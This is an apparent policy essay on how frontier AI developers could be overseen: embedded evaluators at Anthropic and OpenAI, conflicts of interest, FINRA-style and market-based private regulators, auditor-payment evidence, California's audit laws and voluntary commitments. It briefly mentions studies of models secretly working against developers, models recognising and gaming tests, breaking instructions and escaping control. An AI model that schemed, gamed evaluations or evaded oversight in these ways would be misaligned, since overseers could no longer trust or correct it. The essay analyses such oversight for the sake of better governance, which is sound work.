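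Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. METR has the highest level, which adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

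METR's November findings came from an earlier project, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes as separate from the embedded evaluators (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the rate of improvement had about doubled, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

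METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish concedes that this makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would help competitors go faster and so increase the risk that worries METR. That is a serious argument, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

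Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why a verdict alone isn't enough. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so other scientists need to see the evidence and argue about it. Publishing this evidence doesn't always require heavy redaction. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions disclosed in the report.

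OpenAI has allowed less. During the summer pilot, its staff accompanied the two researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the organisations' tasks.

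- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
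- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These projects are useful, and Apollo's terms are better than the summer pilot's. But the projects fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. The NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (WXPR, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

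Apollo may publish what an employee says only if it can confirm the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule prevents mistakes, since one engineer may misunderstand a colleague's project, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that might embarrass it.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It had recently dismissed three safety researchers, apparently over how they shared information with outside partners. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He accuses OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. His dismissal gives him a motive to criticize the company, but the published terms support his accusation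 where access is concerned. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

The American Conservative notes that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports the foundation, was an early investor in Anthropic.

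METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It accepted no payment for the November study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The charge is therefore about an indirect connection through a donor, which is weaker than the direct payment Accenture receives.

The personal ties are harder to dismiss. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, who normally can't review the books of people they have lived with or dated.

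METR's published work shows that it will contradict Anthropic, which suggests that it does not simply want to please its host. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also told readers in November how much evidence Anthropic had redacted.

Friends may still share assumptions, even if they are honest. METR's finding that Anthropic is speeding up was awkward for the company, but it also supports Amodei's argument that the industry needs to slow down. Someone who doubts that argument, as Sacks does, could reasonably want a second evaluator without those ties. Adding one would be better than excluding METR, because few other groups have its experience.

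### What would better terms cost?

**Public payment.** Experimental evidence from other industries suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't pay them. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees, so nuclear plants bear the cost of inspection but can't choose their inspectors. If fifty AI inspectors each cost $500,000 a year, they would cost $25 million in total. This is two and a half times the budget of the American testing centre, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one company with $50 billion in sales. It would be harder to persuade Congress to let an agency pay such salaries, and to stop a later Congress from cutting them.

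**Rotation.** The losses at JPMorgan are a warning against replacing a whole team at once. In a team of six, two people could change every six months. Each would then stay for 18 months, and four or more would always have at least six months' experience. Teams at five developers would need twenty new assignments a year, filled from a small pool of experts. Many of these experts would have to move between competitors, and AI companies already worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals.

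An evaluator who finds an immediate danger should have to tell an official who can act on it, because a report published months later won't stop an attack. But employees may say less to someone who reports to the state, and an administration could use the information against a company it dislikes. The duty should therefore cover only a short list of dangers, such as a model escaping or helping someone make biological weapons. The reports should go to a technical agency, with a copy to Congress, so that political staff can't suppress them.

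A developer shouldn't be able to end an evaluation because it dislikes the findings, and an agency shouldn't be able to dismiss an inspector for the same reason. Segarra's case shows that protection from the agency matters as much as protection from the developer. Employees who raise safety concerns need protection too, and federal rules already forbid nuclear plants to punish workers who take such concerns to the NRC. But protecting evaluators also makes it harder to remove a careless or dishonest one. The rules could let a developer suspend one evaluator's access for a few days while an outside official decides whether to remove them, as long as the rest of the team stays.

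No American agency could staff such a programme now. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad safety principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up officials' expertise. In the meantime, embedded evaluators could do much of the monitoring. A short law could require developers to admit them, set the minimum access and forbid retaliation. However, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says that six people can't audit a frontier developer and that the number should grow as the models become more capable.

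## Can licensed private bodies do the overseeing?

A government that can't hire enough inspectors could license private organisations to oversee AI developers, much as it relies on private accountants to check companies' books. A private overseer could pay specialists more than the civil service does, and a president would have more trouble turning it against a critic. But the companies it oversees would usually fund it, so it might be lenient with them.

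Private oversight has three main models. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. In a regulatory market, developers must buy oversight from one of several competing private regulators licensed by the government. Under Dean Ball's opt-in scheme, developers that accept private oversight get protection from some lawsuits.

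| | Self-regulatory organisation | Regulatory market | Ball's opt-in scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The organisation, subject to the agency's approval | The government sets the goals, and each private regulator writes the detailed rules | Each private body, with government authorisation |
| Who checks developers | The organisation's staff | The regulator that the developer hires | The body that the developer joins |
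| Who pays | Members, through fees | Developers, as customers | Developers, as customers |
| Who punishes | The organisation, or the agency if it fails to act | The private regulator | The government can decertify a body, which ends its members' legal protection |
| Can a developer refuse? | Not if membership is compulsory | No | Yes |

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Thomas (2026) explains how it works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Every brokerage firm must join, and industry fees cover FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes the rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve the important ones. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. FINRA examines its members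 and can fine, suspend or expel them. A broker can appeal to FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The process he describes would become stricter over time.

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, whether it is American or foreign, open or closed.
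2. Developers voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous skills and signs of deception, and works with federal agencies and national laboratories on security matters.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a developer can't release a frontier model in the United States unless it passes.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

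Developers would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis wants a board with a majority of independent members, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The proposal won unusually wide support. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reports that the head of Microsoft endorsed it, that Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, and that even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The White House was considering a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would put the new body under the SEC. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026. The Super Intelligence Force does not have the powers proposed for this body.

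Hassabis runs one of the companies that would pay for the body and have a say in it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sees the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests but wants a precise timetable for making them compulsory. Without one, developers could keep saying the tests weren't reliable enough yet.

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, proposes that Congress require developers to join the Frontier Model Forum from the start. The Forum, an industry group that includes most leading developers, would write and enforce the rules, and a new federal agency would supervise it. For example, if a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer ignored the rule, the Forum could suspend the model, and if the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court.

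FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn quotes its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", but according to SLCG Economic Consulting, it labelled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault, but it worked from public records.

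A scandal in the 1990s better illustrates the danger of a cartel. In 1994, economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' self-regulatory organisation, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to stop the practice. The SEC responded by requiring more public members on the organisation's board.

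An AI version of FINRA would have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. Thomas thinks a government agency could watch a dozen companies closely. That is probably true, but a dozen companies can agree among themselves much more easily than 3,000 can. Each would also provide a large share of the organisation's income, so losing one would matter much more than losing a small brokerage does to FINRA.

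### Regulators that compete for customers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) begins with two problems: officials lack the technical knowledge to write workable rules for AI, and companies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in a regulatory market. They first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

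The proposed solution separates the goal from the method. An elected government sets the goal, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it, and companies must hire one of them. A licensed regulator can write rules, inspect its customers and penalise violations. It can also develop new methods, such as software that constantly samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems handled them.

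Competition should reward a regulator that achieves the same safety with less disruption. If one regulator needed four weeks to test a model and another could do it equally well in four days, developers would switch to the faster one. A government agency with a monopoly has much less reason to look for a faster method. Hadfield and Clark also expect a private regulator to operate in many countries, with a licence from each.

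The government has to be able to tell whether a private regulator is achieving the goal. Fraud happens at banks every day, so officials could compare fraud rates at banks overseen by different regulators. They can't make that comparison for an AI disaster that has never happened, because a good regulator and a useless one would both have a perfect record. Thomas objects that the government would therefore have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the private regulators' work. This is a serious objection, although officials could test only a sample of models. Hadfield and Clark themselves don't think regulatory markets will work in every case.

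### Oversight in exchange for legal protection

Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that joined would have to satisfy a private body that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect it from tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm, when customers misuse its models. The government would authorise the private bodies, with no limit on their number.

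If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. That protection shouldn't apply if the developer's own agents attacked the hospital, because no customer would have misused the model. It probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack.

Whether developers join depends on how much the protection from lawsuits is worth to them. Suppose oversight costs a developer $20 million a year, and it has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion over a customer's misuse. It expects to lose $10 million a year to lawsuits, so it stays out. If the payment would be $5 billion, it expects to lose $50 million a year, so it joins. The protection is worth most to developers whose customers do the most damage, so the private body would have to be strict enough to reject the worst of these developers. Otherwise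 victims would lose their right to sue and get little safety in exchange.

Thomas describes a safeguard in Ball's scheme that lets the government decertify a whole body if one member has a serious safety failure. Every member then loses its protection, so a careful developer would want to join a body that kept careless ones out. Thomas points out that this incentive weakens when a body has only a few members, which is likely in frontier AI.

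### The case for delegation, and five unsolved problems

The clearest advantage of a private body is speed, because it can change its rules without a new statute. If an AI overseer discovered that models had learned to recognise its tests, it could replace the tests within a week.

A private body can also pay market salaries out of its fees, without waiting for Congress to fund it. The American testing centre's budget is less than 1% of FINRA's. Under Thomas's plan, developers would lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the technical rules. These staff would know what to look for, but they might share their employers' view of what is reasonable, which is one way capture happens.

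In their Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider a FINRA-style body a reasonable choice but list five problems its designers have yet to solve. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

A licensed private body might not be independent, because the companies it oversees would fund it. Giving public members a majority on its board may not be enough, since they can gradually acquire conflicts of interest too. A body that tested every leading model before release would also learn things of military value, and foreign spies would try very hard to infiltrate it. If intelligence agencies took control to protect those secrets, the body might in effect become an intelligence agency itself.

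Private overseers may also struggle to gain legitimacy. Governments in Europe and Asia may not accept the verdict of an American body that American companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. Fourth, developers now decide what evaluators may see, and most people who could do the evaluations work for the industry. Finally, nobody can yet reliably measure whether a frontier model is safe, and a certificate can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

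Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work to limit the companies' influence. Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Each developer would also sign a multi-year agreement that tied its funding to access, including access to models it used only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. The body would say that its early verdicts were provisional.

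These are sensible proposals, but someone has to fund the standards. If Congress does, the body becomes less independent of politics and annual budgets. A foundation could pay instead, but METR's critics have shown how quickly a donor's connections to a developer become an issue.

### What happens when a company pays its auditor?

The best evidence comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

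The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system. These plants couldn't choose their auditors, because the researchers assigned auditors at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

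Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot in their smoke, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a pollution limit, and plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

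Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the problem was how auditors were hired and paid, rather than unusual dishonesty among Gujarat's auditors.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each mattered. The fixed fee was also higher than what plants usually paid, which may have bought more careful work. It would also be harder to prove that an AI evaluator had lied, because two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities, while a second technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again and get roughly the right answer.

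Even so, AI evaluation today looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has made the same point about evaluators' contracts with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### How the aviation regulator delegated to Boeing

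The FAA, which Amodei takes as his model for overseeing AI, delegates much of its work. It lets Boeing employees certify on its behalf that parts of a new aircraft meet safety rules. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005, Boeing chose and managed these employees. Boeing had about 1,500 of them while it was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

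The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. In the original design it acted weakly and only at high speed. Boeing later made it much stronger and extended it to low speeds, where a single faulty sensor could set it off. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about this change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

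In its 2020 investigation report, the US House transportation committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Delegation was therefore only part of the failure. The FAA could have asked harder questions with the staff it had, and Boeing might have deceived full-time government inspectors as well. But an agency that hands over most of the detailed work has fewer chances to notice that a minor system has become dangerous.

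Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but kept delegation. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign them an adviser at the agency. A company can face penalties if its managers interfere with these employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without the pilot. The FAA can't delegate decisions about new critical features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

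In 2024 an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the risk of interference. But managers could still punish employees through their pay or layoff ranking. An AI developer's staff would be in a similar position if they certified their employer's models for the government.

### How competition makes overseers lenient

Private overseers can feel this pressure even when they aren't employees. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency that gave a low rating risked losing the next job to a competitor. Moody's gave its highest rating to thousands of these securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest comparison to AI developers that fund their own evaluators.

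Suppose an AI overseer has five customers that each pay it $2 million a year, and it finds a dangerous fault in one customer's model. If it reports the fault, it loses that customer to a more lenient competitor, and its income falls from $10 million to $8 million. If it passes the model, it keeps all $10 million. Honest overseers lose business every time this happens, and eventually only lenient ones are left.

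The government could repeat the tests on a random sample of models and remove the licence of any overseer that has passed a faulty one. If officials retest 20% of models, an overseer that hides a fault has an 80% chance of keeping its $10 million and a 20% chance of losing it all. It can expect $8 million, the same as if it had been honest. If officials retest more than 20%, honesty is more profitable. If they retest only 5%, the overseer can expect $9.5 million from hiding the fault, which is $1.5 million more than from honesty.

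The number of customers matters a great deal.

| Customers of the overseer | Share of models the government must retest |
|---|---|
| 10 | More than 10% |
| 5 | More than 20% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 1 | Even 100% only makes honesty and lying pay equally |

An overseer with only one customer loses all its income if it reports a fault and the customer leaves, so losing its licence for lying would be no worse. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so an overseer might easily depend on one or two of them. The government could fine a dishonest overseer as well as removing its licence, or it could assign customers by lot, as in Gujarat. An honest overseer then wouldn't lose the customer, so it would have much less to gain from hiding a fault.

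However, assigning overseers at random would remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark value, since a developer couldn't choose the overseer with the four-day test. As a compromise, each developer could choose its regular overseer, and the government could send a different one, picked at random, to repeat some of the tests.

### What the government can't give away

The government has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If each overseer could choose, one might allow an agent to break its instructions in one run in 1,000 and another in one run in 100, and developers would have a reason to prefer the second. Hadfield and Freedman also argue, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, that institutions that answer to the public should make such choices because they are about values. A common limit prevents overseers from competing by lowering the standard, but they could still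 attract developers by testing badly.

The remedy for bad testing is spot checks, which require officials who can run the tests themselves. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year and retesting one model costs $1 million. Retesting all of them would cost $20 million a year. Retesting 30% would cost $6 million, which is still more than half of the American testing centre's budget, so the centre would need more money and staff.

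The government must also be able to license overseers and remove them. A threat to remove one is credible only if another overseer can take over its work. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the number of large international audit firms fell from five to four, and officials have since been wary of destroying another. If only two organisations could evaluate a frontier model, a government might hesitate to remove either one, even after a serious failure.

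The supervisor may also need to take a task back. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of a database that tracks trading across American markets, which an organisation under FINRA's supervision runs (CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*). The industry had been arguing over who should pay for it, and critics objected to how much personal data it collected. The SEC could propose this because it had ordered the database's creation and still had authority over it.

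Enforcement is the last power the government has to keep. A private overseer can expel a developer or refuse to certify it, but if the developer releases the model anyway, only the state can force the developer to stop. In finance, the SEC can bring its own case when FINRA doesn't act. An AI agency would need the same power, because a developer and its overseer might both prefer to keep a violation quiet.

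### What California has enacted

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that use some of these ideas. SB 813 creates a class of independent verification organisations, private AI auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing risk. AB 1405 creates a register of all auditors who check whether companies' AI controls comply with state law.

The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for these organisations and the procedure for suspending or removing them. Reasons for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. An organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, but only at market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and on relevant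 changes in its funding.

No company has to hire a licensed private body, and a developer that does gets only a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court can therefore give little weight to a lenient audit, so developers have less reason to buy one.

Earlier versions of the bill were much closer to Ball's scheme. One would have let certification protect developers in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Another would have created a state commission on AI safety, a provision that was still in the bill in July. Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed. The bill's source was Fathom, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wrote the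 article with Hadfield. The idea has therefore had fewer independent supporters than the number of publications might suggest.

AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors, not developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial interest is likely to affect their judgement. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

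Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The version that Newsom signed only stops them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, according to the official summaries on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so an auditor could apply to a company immediately after giving it a favourable report.

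OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian system of standards (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI had reason to support them, since they don't require it to undergo an audit and might help it in court if it chooses to.

SB 813 lets California license and remove private overseers, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk and leaves applicants to propose their own benchmarks and methods. It also doesn't tell the agency to repeat any of their tests. A lenient organisation could therefore do well for some time before anyone noticed its leniency, although it could lose its licence after a scandal.

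Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful models. If California requires these evaluators, it will also have to decide who chooses and pays them, because SB 813 lets the developer do both.

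## What have voluntary measures achieved?

AI developers don't have to hire California's new auditors, and most of what they do about safety is also voluntary. Voluntary promises vary a great deal in value. A restaurant's promise of "excellent hygiene" means almost nothing, because nobody could prove that the restaurant had broken it. A promise to let customers walk into the kitchen is more useful because it is specific and outsiders can check it. It is worth more still if the restaurant keeps it on a busy night, when visitors get in the cooks' way. But it does nothing about a dirty restaurant next door that has made no promise.

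The same four tests apply to AI companies' promises: whether each promise is specific, whether outsiders can check it, whether it holds under commercial pressure, and whether it extends to companies that would rather not make it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The commitments included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

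Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave it a point for each question where the documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%. The whole group settled the rest.

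| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of the other ten | 41% |
| Apple, the lowest of those ten | 13% |

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The results varied even more by topic. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The researchers found no evidence that any company had supported efforts to help citizens understand AI.

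Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports imply 17%. Companies scored best on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92%. Half the companies didn't make such models, so most of them kept the promise without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%.

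A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the company may protect its weights well without saying so. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. Some of the wording was too vague to test. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as empowering them.

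The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have done the same work without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and what they would have done anyway. They also want future commitments to be precise and to fit each company's business, because a commitment to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that trains no models.

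### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more demanding promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy listed dangerous abilities that a future model might have and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this promise.

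Anthropic argues that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement of the new policy that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards anyway, but it couldn't use such unclear evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act. It had also expected governments to respond as AI became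 more capable, but the American government had moved the other way. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any company could put in place alone. A RAND study had found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy was a weaker promise than many people thought. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version broadened this exception to cover any competitor about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily think it was binding.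 According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers think Anthropic simply broke its word.

The new policy keeps the safeguards that Anthropic had already introduced. It also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to set out a "roadmap" of safety goals that it calls public but non-binding. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept, partly because the reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

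To comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and began using them in May 2025. Eleven other companies adopted similar policies, which later became a model for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic kept the less expensive parts of its policy but dropped the commitment to pause development, which would have been the most expensive part, before it ever had to carry out a pause.

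### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord creates no new legal duties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". The deadlines in the table come from a 3 December meeting between the companies and the administration, which CNA reported.

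| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the abilities and behaviour of its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | 31 December 2026 |
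| External auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet and work out common standards. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops.

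The Accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check the companies, but vague about what they should check. It doesn't say how often a model may break into other systems before a company has to stop using it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, until the common standards exist, its own standard. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. None of the four layers includes a public report, so an outsider may learn in January that a company has hired an auditor but never learn what the auditor found.

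The signatures of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have some significance, because Musk's xAI was not among the 16 companies that made the earlier commitments and Zuckerberg has resisted calls for a slowdown. But they may have signed because the Accord requires so little. Anthropic and OpenAI already had plans for outside evaluators, so the audit duty may require little new from either. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

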